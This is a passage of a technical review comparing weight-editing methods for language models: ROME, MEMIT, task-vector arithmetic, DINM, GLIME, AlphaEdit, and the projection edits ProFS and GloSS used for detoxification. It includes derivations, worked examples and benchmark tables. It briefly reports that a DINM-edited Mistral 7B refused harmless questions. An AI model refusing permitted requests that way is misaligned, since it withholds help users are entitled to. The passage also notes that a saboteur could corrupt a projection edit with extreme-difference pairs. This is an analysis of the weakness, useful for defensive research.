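DPO produces a lasting change and a model that runs as before, but gradient descent on preferences determines the new weights.

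Activation steering changes hidden states while the model runs, for example by adding a fixed vector at one layer. The weights stay the same, and the new behaviour disappears when the developer switches the intervention off. Filtered decoding changes only how the system picks tokens, for example by using a classifier to reject toxic candidates. Uppaal and colleagues note that such methods can make generation slow.

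Some interventions can be made either at run time or in the weights. A feed-forward block outputs Wm, where W is the value matrix and m is the list of neuron coefficients. Removing a subspace from this output at run time gives (I − P)(Wm), where P is the projection onto that subspace. Editing the matrix gives ((I − P)W)m, which is the same vector. Adding a fixed vector to the block's output at every position is the same as changing its bias, a constant that GPT-2's blocks include but many newer models' blocks lack. In these cases, steering and editing differ only in where the developer stores the change. An intervention that the system recomputes for each text generally has no equivalent in the weights.

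Projection edits are the simplest family of weight edits. They replace a weight matrix W with (I − P)W, which removes the directions that P projects onto. ProFS is one example. Applying the same projection again has no effect because those directions are already gone.

### Editing facts with ROME and MEMIT

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a single fact, such as the city where a model places the Space Needle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the value matrix W as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for each key k. Here the key is the whole list of neuron coefficients for a token, not the key vector of a single neuron.

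"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looks for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. The researchers gave the model 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Around the same place, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6, so the paper's editing method, ROME, edits a feed-forward block in the middle layers.

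The edit has three steps:

1. The key k\* represents the subject. ROME averages the coefficients on the last token of the subject's name over texts that put different random words in front of it.
2. The value v\* represents the new fact. Gradient descent searches for a block output that makes the model predict the new answer, while a KL penalty keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original. The weights do not change during this search.
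3. The new matrix Ŵ has to return v\* for k\* and disturb the stored keys K and values V as little as possible. ROME therefore minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The matrix C = KKᵀ records which neurons fire together and how strongly. Nobody has the full list of stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, as required. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

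ROME uses C to shift the change towards neurons that ordinary text rarely uses. Suppose a block has two neurons, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron is much more active on ordinary text. For the key (1, 1), ROME puts about 99% of the change on the second neuron's value vector. The block's output for the key (1, 0) then shifts by only about 1% as much as its output for the edited fact. If ROME treated both neurons alike, the figure would be 50%.

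To test ROME on difficult edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. They made 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model ranked the new answer above the true one almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it ranked the true answer higher in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new statement reduced that figure to 40.4%. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city does not change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

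MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the exact constraint and minimise the total squared error over old and new associations. The change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys as columns, and R contains the differences between the desired and current values. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and a larger λ protects the old associations more. For a single fact, Δ equals ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. If q is 9, MEMIT moves the block's output 90% of the way to its target, whereas ROME always moves it the whole way. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in turn, and each layer takes an equal share of the remaining difference.

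*CaseEdit* (2025) gives a simpler version of MEMIT's problem that penalises the size of Δ. This amounts to replacing C₀ with a multiple of the identity matrix. The edit stays small, but it no longer avoids the neurons that ordinary text activates most.

### Weight arithmetic

Weight arithmetic treats all of a model's weights as one long vector θ. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on a task and subtract the original weights to get a task vector:

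τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

The edited model is θ_new = θ_pre + λτ, where τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights θ_pre. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning on abusive text raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, λ = −1 lowers it to 0.47.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 large on highly toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. They scored 1,000 outputs from each model with Detoxify.

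| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | More than 10¹⁰ |

A random vector of the same size changed neither score, so the direction of the task vector matters. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments destroyed its fluency, because that objective has no limit, whereas λ sets how much of the task vector is subtracted. The advantage of subtraction over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, because it rests on 8 toxic outputs for subtraction and 18 for fine-tuning.

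A variant uses two fine-tuned models with opposite behaviours, A and B:

θ_new = θ + λ(θ_A − θ_B)

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels out anything both models learned, such as the format of the training data. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) uses this difference to steer behaviour, and *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) uses it to set the strength of a writing style.

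Researchers have also used subtraction to reduce untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025). But a model's output is not a linear function of its weights, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining task vectors can have effects that a linear approximation does not predict. Adding task vectors works best when they are nearly at right angles to each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for their image-classification tasks typically were, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks such as reading digits. Toxic text has much in common with informal text, so subtracting a task vector for toxicity may also make a model worse at informal writing.

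### Borderline cases

ROME uses gradient descent to find v\*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) makes this explicit when it applies the method to a language model with a different architecture. The search involves no preferences and changes no weights. In GPT-2 XL, it adjusts 1,600 numbers, and the formula then determines the change to a matrix of about 10 million weights. ROME and MEMIT therefore count as weight edits.

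Weight arithmetic is a less clear case, because it begins with at least one ordinary fine-tuning run. The toxicity experiment still qualifies, since the training data were comments rather than preference pairs and the subtraction produced weights that training had not. But a developer could also compute a task vector from a DPO run. Adding that vector with λ = 1 would reproduce the DPO model, so it would not be an alternative to DPO. Weight arithmetic is best regarded as a weight edit that still requires the computation of fine-tuning.

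DINM does not meet the definition, although *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an editing method. It starts from one adversarial prompt with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the hidden states of the two responses differ most, then trains that layer's value matrix for a few steps to make the safe response more likely. A KL penalty on an unrelated question limits side effects. DINM is therefore supervised fine-tuning of a single matrix, and it uses the unsafe response only to choose the layer.

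DINM performed well compared with DPO in a test with adversarial prompts. The safety score is the average share of safe responses across two kinds of harmful request, and TriviaQA measures factual knowledge.

| Model | Safety, Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 55.2% | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 84.2% | 50.1% | 93.7% | 6.1% |
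| DINM | 92.2% | 51.6% | 97.1% | 42.9% |

The DPO run on Mistral is a weak baseline, because its TriviaQA score of 6.1% suggests severe overfitting. DINM also appends an instruction to every request. In a separate test on Mistral, this instruction alone raised the average safety score from about 46% to 72%. Full DINM reached 97%, so the weight change accounts for only about half of the gain. Editing a randomly chosen layer instead reduced the score to 68%, which supports DINM's method of selecting the layer.

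Wang and colleagues argue that DINM removes toxicity from the weights, while DPO only stops the model from activating the toxic ones. According to a classifier trained to detect toxicity in the weights, toxicity fell by 2.72% after DINM and barely changed after DPO. That is a small change to explain such a large difference in behaviour, and Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

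GLIME, from Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, combines fact editing with preference training. Each edit minimises the sum of three losses, one for the new fact, one for a few earlier edits and one for preferences:

L_pref = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x))

This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model. The preference pairs are unrelated to the edited facts and are there to preserve the model's general behaviour. GLIME runs gradient descent on all three losses for three epochs, so it is preference training with an editing goal. When the preference loss was removed, the share of edited facts that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could state only fell from 83.0% to 82.6%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required those facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. GLIME took 8.9 seconds per edit, while MEMIT, which calculates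 the change directly, took 27.8, so direct calculation is not always faster than training.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) changes a model's hidden states rather than its weights. It trains a small network on preference pairs to estimate from those hidden states how good a response will be. As the model writes, the system repeatedly adjusts the hidden states to raise the estimate, with 100 gradient steps in most of the tests. The adjustments depend on the text so far, so one fixed change to the weights could not reproduce them.

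DPO mostly did better than Pref-CTRL in Ashrafi and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that Pref-CTRL matches it. They compared the full Pref-CTRL method with DPO on two datasets and two models, with three language models as judges. DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 was 1.8 points. With the newest judge, GPT-5.1, DPO led in every setting, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. Each method had the higher average reward-model score in two of the four settings. Pref-CTRL comes close to DPO without changing any weights, but it needs more computation to generate each response.

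| Method | Lasting change to the weights | Calculated without preference training | Runs like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROME and MEMIT | Yes | Yes, after a search for the target vector | Yes |
| Weight arithmetic | Yes | Only if the fine-tuning used no preferences | Yes |
| DINM | Yes | No, supervised training of one matrix | Yes, with an added instruction |
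| GLIME | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pref-CTRL | No | No | No |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |

### What repeated edits do to a model

A developer who keeps a model's facts up to date has to edit it again and again. ROME's formula shows why this is risky. If a second edit with key k₂ changes its own fact's value by r, it changes the value for an earlier edit's key k₁ by

r · (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

The interference between two edits is zero only if their keys happen to be unrelated in the sense that C defines. C comes from ordinary text, so it gives earlier edits no special protection. Each edit may interfere only slightly with earlier ones, but the effect accumulates over thousands of edits.

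*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked this process in GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily as edits accumulated, and eventually the model broke down. ROME inserted new facts reliably until that point. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, MEMIT inserted facts less reliably, but the model forgot almost three times fewer of the earlier ones. MEMIT's softer constraint may explain part of this trade-off. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* examines the damage inside the model in an artificial setting, where editing one fact distorts the model's representations.

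Applying edits together is much safer than applying them one after another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, using MEMIT in one batch and ROME in sequence. After MEMIT, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After ROME, it gave the new answer for only 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. Even plain fine-tuning did better than ROME, at 69.6% and 24.1%.

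MEMIT loses this advantage if the edits arrive one at a time. Jung and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fact by fact, using a 3,000-case split of MQuAKE-Remastered, a dataset of altered facts, and then ran benchmarks unrelated to the edits. R-ROME is a version of ROME that other researchers modified to be more stable.

| Model | WinoGrande | ARC | MathQA | SQuAD 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
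| Unedited | 74.8% | 80.2% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| R-ROME | 51.4% | 23.4% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| MEMIT | 50.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.6% | 77.2% | 40.4% | 65.4% | 48.1% |
| GLIME | 71.6% | 77.2% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 48.6% |

WinoGrande offers two answers per question, and ARC usually offers four, so the models edited with R-ROME and MEMIT were guessing. They had also lost most of the edits. The R-ROME model could state 7.4% of the new facts, and the MEMIT model 1.4%.

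### Null-space editing

AlphaEdit, the most successful of the calculated edits in that test, restricts each change to the null space of the model's existing knowledge. The aim is a change Δ that satisfies

ΔK₀ = 0

where K₀ contains the keys to protect. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the block's output for those keys stays exactly the same. To achieve this, the editor multiplies the update on the right by a projection onto directions that the protected keys do not use. In the example with two neurons, if ordinary text used only the first one, the whole change would go into the second neuron's value vector and ordinary text would not shift at all. In a real model, ordinary text uses almost every direction at least slightly, so the editor has to settle for directions that it uses very little.

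Null-space edits and projection edits both apply a projection, but to opposite sides of the matrix. A projection edit limits what the block can write for any input, while a null-space edit limits which inputs the change affects.

The protection has limits. After the same sequence of edits, the AlphaEdit model predicted 91.2% of the new answers when Jung and colleagues supplied the correct preceding tokens, but only 60.4% when it had to write the whole answer. GLIME scored 93.7% and 83.0% on the same two tests. In a longer run of 5,000 edits from another dataset, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's stayed much more stable. These comparisons come from GLIME's developers and cover only models with seven or eight billion weights, but they show that null-space editing delays the damage and does not prevent it.

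### Edits of facts and edits of behaviour

The evidence on collapse comes from editing facts, and much of it may not apply to a behaviour such as toxicity. ROME and MEMIT need a subject whose last token supplies the key. Abusive text has no such subject, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues left both methods out of their detoxification tests. *CounterMoral* (2026) adapts ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase describing an action. This works for a judgement about a particular act, but a general tendency to be abusive is not tied to any one phrase.

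The number of edits also differs. The models in these studies broke down after hundreds or thousands of separate edits, each of which could make the weights larger. A projection edit removes a few directions once and never makes a value vector longer. Removing more directions for one behaviour after another would eventually harm the model, but a developer cannot predict how soon from the studies of fact editing.

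A single behaviour edit can do more damage than a single factual edit because it affects the model's response to every prompt. After Mistral 7B was trained on one example with DINM, it sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court. Null-space protection would be hard to apply here because ordinary prompts can lead to toxic continuations, so the keys to protect overlap with the keys whose output has to change.

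## How a projection edit removes a behaviour

To make a ProFS edit, a developer compares a model's hidden states on toxic and non-toxic texts, finds the few directions that account for most of the difference, and stops the feed-forward blocks from writing along them. This requires running the texts through the model only once.

### The ProFS calculation

The developer starts with N pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. For GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues used 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made from Wikipedia sentences. The calculation at each edited layer has six steps:

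1. Run all the texts through the model and record the hidden state of each text's last token. The toxic texts' hidden states form the rows of a matrix X⁺, and those of their non-toxic partners form the rows of X⁻. In GPT-2 medium both matrices are 500 by 1,024.
2. Subtract one from the other: T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻.
3. Average the rows of X⁻ to get the mean vector μ, and remove its direction from every difference: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
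4. Apply the SVD: T = UΣVᵀ.
5. Keep the first k right singular vectors and build the projection onto the toxic subspace: P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.
6. Replace the MLP value matrix W with (I − P)W.

The edit covers every layer from a chosen middle layer to the last, and each layer has its own P. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a filter that acts before the block's output returns to the residual stream.

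At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, dot products with the output vectors show that μ promotes commas, "and" and "the". The first two singular vectors promote swearwords. The third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth promotes "nation", "globalization" and "empire". Uppaal and colleagues therefore treat the first two as representing toxicity and the later ones as representing topics. A second sample of 500 texts gave much the same result.

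Step 3, called centring, protects the common words. It makes every row of T orthogonal to μ, so every direction that the SVD finds in those rows is also orthogonal to μ. The edit therefore leaves whatever the block writes along μ unchanged.

Without centring, the edited GPT-2 medium had a perplexity of 94.9, compared with 32.5 with centring and 29.7 before any edit. It continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and an invented Latin name, while the centred version finished the familiar sentence. Yet its toxicity score, which is Detoxify's average rating of the continuations, was 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the centred version, because a broken model can score well when it no longer writes sentences that could insult anyone.

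### The factor model

Uppaal and colleagues justify the subtraction with a model from factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. It splits the hidden states of a toxic text and its non-toxic partner into parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

The numbers a⁺ and a⁻ are the amounts of the common-word direction in each text. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f measures how strongly the toxic text expresses each one. C and g play the same roles for context, such as the subject of the text, and u⁺ and u⁻ are random noise.

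Both texts have the same context term, so it cancels in the subtraction. Centring then removes what is left of μ. The result is noise plus the toxic part, without any component the toxic part had along μ. Without noise, the top k singular vectors would span this centred toxic subspace exactly.

With noise, the error depends on how strong the noise is compared with the weakest toxic direction:

‖P − P\*‖ ≤ c · ‖G‖ / σ_k

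Here P\* is the projection onto the true centred subspace, G is the matrix of noise terms, σ_k is the k-th singular value of the noise-free differences, and c is a constant. For a single toxic direction and independent noise, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N + 1/√D, where D is the length of the hidden state. With D = 1,024, that sum is 0.17 for 50 pairs, 0.08 for 500 and 0.06 for 1,000. The toxicity of the edited GPT-2 medium followed a similar pattern, falling from 30.6% to 28.6% with 100 pairs, 26.8% with 500 and 26.6% with 1,000.

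The assumption that paired texts share a context is doubtful for these data. In one pair, the non-toxic text describes a television advertisement with Donald Trump Jr. and the toxic text describes one with Snoop Dogg. In another, the supposedly toxic text praises an episode of a show and contains nothing abusive. Differences in subject therefore remain after the subtraction, which may be why the third and fourth singular vectors represent topics. If these differences are systematic, they are not independent noise, and adding more pairs will not remove them.

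### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the first for toxicity and the second for something irrelevant. Two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Leaving out the centring step,

T = [3, 1; 3, −1] and TᵀT = [18, 0; 0, 2]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The right singular vectors of T are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. The top one is (1, 0), with a singular value of √18 ≈ 4.2, and the other is (0, 1), with √2 ≈ 1.4. The average difference is (3, 0), so averaging finds the same direction.

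If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes (−3, 1). The average is now (0, 1), which has no toxicity component. But TᵀT is still [18, 0; 0, 2], because it sums ttᵀ over the differences t, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. The SVD therefore still returns (1, 0).

To apply the edit, take a block with three neurons whose value vectors are (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (0, 2). With k = 1, the projection is P = [1, 0; 0, 0], and

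(I − P)W = [0, 0; 0, 1] · [2, −1, 0; 1, 3, 2] = [0, 0, 0; 1, 3, 2]

With neuron coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 1, the edit changes the block's output from (1.5, 4.5) to (0, 4.5). No coefficients can now produce a toxic component. The edit also changes the second neuron, though its value vector pointed away from toxicity. When it fired alone, that neuron used to make the hidden state less toxic, but now it has no effect on toxicity.

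The direction remains in the hidden state, however, because attention, earlier layers and the token's initial vector can all still contribute to it. Each layer also has its own toxic subspace, so a later block can add back a direction that was removed only from an earlier one. This helps explain why toxicity in GPT-2 medium fell from 48.0% to 26.8% rather than to zero. It may also explain why an edited Mistral 7B could still discuss a swearword's origin when Uppaal and colleagues asked about it.

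### An axis without a preferred end

ProFS is resistant to label flips because it doesn't depend on which text in a pair is labelled toxic. It finds an axis along which the texts differ, without identifying which end of the axis is bad.

In a test on GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. After the edit, toxicity was 26.8% with no labels flipped and 28.2% with half of them flipped, a difference within the variation between runs. Labels that are half wrong carry no signal, so the edit must work because whoever built the pairs chose texts that differed in toxicity, and because the developer decided to remove what the SVD finds.

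If every label is flipped, T₀ becomes −T₀ and the SVD returns the same axis, so the edit is unchanged, as Uppaal and colleagues note. This is useful if the labels were flipped by mistake. But a developer who deliberately reversed every label to make a toxic model for research would still get a less toxic one, because the projection removes the axis regardless of its sign.

The invariance is not quite exact, because μ is averaged over the texts labelled non-toxic, and flipping labels puts toxic texts into that average. Uppaal and colleagues argue that this matters little because the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction at every layer of GPT-2 medium. Suppose the non-toxic mean is (0, 100) and the toxic mean is (3, 100). Centring the difference (3, 1) with the non-toxic mean gives (3, 0), and with the toxic mean gives about (2.97, −0.09).

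Using the wrong vectors for the mean would matter much more. In a web article about ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues describe μ as the mean of the differences. In the worked example that mean is (3, 0), so removing it would delete the toxic direction from the data, and the SVD would return the irrelevant one. The paper avoids this problem by computing μ from the non-toxic texts.

A projection edit can remove the wrong quality when the texts in each pair differ mainly in length or topic. Suppose the first coordinate represents toxicity and the second represents length. The labels are correct, but the toxic text is longer in one pair and shorter in the other, so the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4). Averaging gives (1, 0), which is toxicity. The SVD gives (0, 1), which is length, because it ranks directions by the sum of squares, so the large length differences add up instead of cancelling. An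 edit with k = 1 would then remove length and leave toxicity untouched. Ignoring the sign can therefore make the edit worse when the labels are correct. If the toxic text were always longer, with a difference of (1, 4) in every pair, averaging would also mix the two qualities.

Squaring also gives pairs with unusually large differences a lot of influence, since a difference ten times as long counts a hundred times as much. A saboteur might therefore corrupt the edit by adding pairs with extreme differences in some harmless quality, though not by flipping labels.

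Suppose the developer wants more of a quality, such as warmth. If the pairs contrast warm and cold replies and the SVD finds an axis for warmth, the projection sets the component along that axis to zero, whether it was +2 (warm) or −2 (cold). The edit could therefore make the model neutral but not warmer. Replacing I − P with I + P would double warm and cold components alike. Making the model warmer takes a signed change, such as adding a vector that points towards warmth.

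Uppaal and colleagues extended ProFS beyond swearing to 19 kinds of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o mini judged the edited Mistral 7B's responses against the original's, and the edited model's win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. All 19 are behaviours to suppress, so the results do not show that a projection can strengthen a desirable one.

Another edit keeps the sign. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) averages the vectors that enter a layer's output matrix, separately for toxic and non-toxic texts, and computes the signed difference

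δ = μ_T − μ_N

The method then subtracts from the matrix a rank-one update built from δ and μ_T. If half the labels are wrong, the two averages are nearly equal and δ is close to zero. If all the labels are wrong, δ reverses and the edit pushes the model towards toxicity. The method is therefore more sensitive to bad labels than ProFS, but it can represent a preference for one end of an axis.

### Choosing the directions and the layers

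Toxic directions remain if k is too small, but the edit removes topics and other useful content if k is too large. Uppaal and colleagues estimated k with ScreeNot, a statistical procedure that finds how many singular values to keep for the best low-rank approximation of noisy data. With 50 pairs and an upper limit of 10, the estimate was usually two or three directions per layer, and occasionally four or five. Because the best approximation of the differences may not be the best estimate of toxicity, they used this result only to narrow the range, then chose k by cross-validation (testing on held-out data).

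They used k = 2 directions for GPT-2 medium and k = 10 for the larger models. According to their web article, they kept the directions that promoted toxic-looking words. A person therefore has to judge which directions concern toxicity, because the calculation doesn't identify them. Two directions may also be too few at some layers. At layer 16 of GPT-2 medium, the third singular vector promotes words for genitals and sexual violence, alongside harmless ones such as "nearby" and "adjoining".

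The range of edited layers has a large effect. Uppaal and colleagues tested five ranges in GPT-2 medium, using 500 pairs:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Uppaal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that lower layers process shallow features of text and higher layers process meaning. This explains why editing the lower layers harms fluency, but not why it makes the model so much more toxic. The same six steps can therefore strengthen the behaviour they are meant to remove, so a developer has to test the edited model.

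They conclude that editing the higher layers is best. It does give the lowest toxicity, but editing layers 10–20 achieves three quarters of that reduction for about a quarter of the increase in perplexity. A developer who cares more about fluency might prefer the middle range. (The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the first edited layer for GPT-2, while its appendix gives layer 15. The 26.8% comes from layers 15–24.)

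### GloSS and the case for a shared subspace

In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed Global Toxic Subspace Suppression (GloSS), a projection edit that uses a single toxic subspace for the whole model. They revised the work in January 2026 as *Projecting Out the Malice*, with newer models and more tests.

They first tested Lee and colleagues' simpler idea that toxicity resides in particular value vectors. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and ranked the value vectors by how closely they aligned with the classifier's toxic direction. Deleting the top 500 lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity of 48% by only 8 percentage points, and Qwen3 0.6B's by 4 points.

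Duan and colleagues attribute this to how value vectors add up. Vectors that are not toxic individually can combine into a toxic output, and a negative coefficient reverses a vector's effect. One value vector in GPT-2 medium promotes fragments such as "atch" and "encer" when its coefficient is positive, but "damn" and "freaking" when it is negative. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so large reversals are possible only in models like Qwen3, whose coefficients can take any value. Since 500 vectors are only about 0.5% of those in GPT-2 medium, many mildly toxic ones may also have remained.

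A projection edit deals with both possibilities, because once every value vector at a layer is orthogonal to a direction, every weighted sum of them is too. The deletion test therefore supports ProFS as much as GloSS.

They object that ProFS estimates a separate subspace at each layer. In the factor model, they multiply the toxic term by a number α that represents how strongly a layer expresses toxicity. Where α is small, noise dominates the differences, and the SVD returns directions largely unrelated to toxicity. To test this, they used 500 pairs to find the top direction at every layer. In GPT-2 medium, only the middle layers consistently gave swearwords. The first layer gave words such as "Painter" and "proper", and the last two gave single letters, punctuation and stopwords.

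This objection applies only partly to ProFS. ProFS does not edit the early layers, so the problem affects only the last few. Duan and colleagues also analysed the blocks' outputs, whereas ProFS uses hidden states, which still contain what the middle layers added. The directions that ProFS finds in the late layers may therefore be more toxic than this test suggests.

It is also unclear whether noise is the cause. Uppaal and colleagues compared subspaces from different samples of pairs and found them very highly correlated, even when one came from 50 pairs and the other from 500. A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong thing, such as a regular difference in punctuation. More data would reduce noise but would not correct such a direction.

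The evidence that layers share toxic directions is mixed. The five most toxic directions in GPT-2 medium, from layers 14 to 21, are nearly parallel, which is good evidence that those layers share a direction. In the 2026 analysis, though, other pairs of layers had less similar directions. Duan and colleagues also added 100 times a middle layer's toxic direction to the average activation at the first and last layers, and the top tokens became swearwords. But they used the same output vectors to read off the tokens at every layer, so adding enough of any direction that promotes swearwords would put swearwords at the top at any layer. The test therefore shows little about how the first and last layers work.

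GloSS has four steps:

1. At each layer, take the differences between the blocks' outputs for toxic and non-toxic texts, centre them, and keep the top k singular vectors as candidates.
2. Find the tokens that each candidate promotes most, and score the candidate by the share of them that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates whose scores are at least one or two standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model. Reduce them to a few principal components, enough to account for 75% or 80% of their variance.
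4. Project these components out of the value matrices from a chosen layer to the last.

The resulting subspace is small. It has 4 dimensions out of 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, and 8 out of 4,096 in Qwen3 8B.

The 2026 version compares GloSS with ProFS and with two altered versions of GloSS, one that skips the ranking by bad words and one that removes a random subspace of the same size, orthogonal to the toxic one. The figures are toxicity scores for the first ten tokens of each continuation, using the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

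| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GloSS | GloSS without ranking | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.1% | 27.7% | 26.2% | 28.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.3% | 29.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46.9% | 22.7% | 21.4% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 37.4% | 28.3% | 30.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 29.6% | 24.5% | 30.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 23.1% | 22.8% | 26.7% | 41.4% |

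Removing random directions barely affects toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. In Qwen3 8B, removing random directions also raises perplexity from 10.6 to 13.8, while GloSS raises it to 11.4.

GloSS beats ProFS on all six models, but by less than two points on three of them. Without the ranking step, it does worse than ProFS on four of the six. Pooling directions across layers therefore gives no consistent advantage by itself, and much of the improvement seems to come from the list of bad words. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling, because GloSS also starts at an earlier layer than ProFS in four of the models.

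GloSS is also sensitive to the amount of data and the choice of layers. With 50 pairs, it lowered the toxicity of Qwen3 8B only to 42.8%, compared with 25.3% with 500 pairs. Using more than 500 brought little further improvement. Removing a toxic direction from every layer is not safe, even if the direction exists throughout the model. In the 2025 version, projecting from layer 2 upwards in Mistral 7B raised perplexity from 7.5 to 231.7, while starting at layer 3 raised it only to 9.7.

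### What the list of bad words adds

The ranking step automatically identifies which directions concern toxicity, which the SVD alone does not show. Uppaal and colleagues identified them by inspecting the words. If the pairs differ mainly in length, the top direction is unlikely to promote swearwords, so GloSS would discard it and keep a toxic direction from further down the SVD's order, if k is large enough to include one.

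The published score uses only the words at one end of an axis, but an SVD can return either v or −v, since both describe the same axis. If a toxic axis has its toxic words at the other end, the scored words may all be harmless, and GloSS would then drop the axis. Scoring both ends and keeping the higher score would fix this.

The list also narrows the meaning of toxicity to particular words. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, point out that toxicity is often subtle and depends on context, so it is hard to detect from individual tokens. A contemptuous sentence without a swearword may not affect the ranking. The edit may also impair harmless writing about sex and gender, because the second direction that GloSS removes in GPT-J promotes "males", "Males", "Sex" and "Females". Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would barely change as a result if few of them discuss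 the subject.

The directions for some of the other models are harder to check. The 2026 version lists the same top words for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as the 2025 version listed for OPT 6.7B and Mistral 7B. Models with different vocabularies are very unlikely to produce identical lists, so this is probably a copying error.

Duan and colleagues say that any other signal of toxicity, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list. The method could then cover behaviours with no typical vocabulary, but the developer would need a classifier that recognises the behaviour, and the classifier's mistakes would affect which directions the edit removes.

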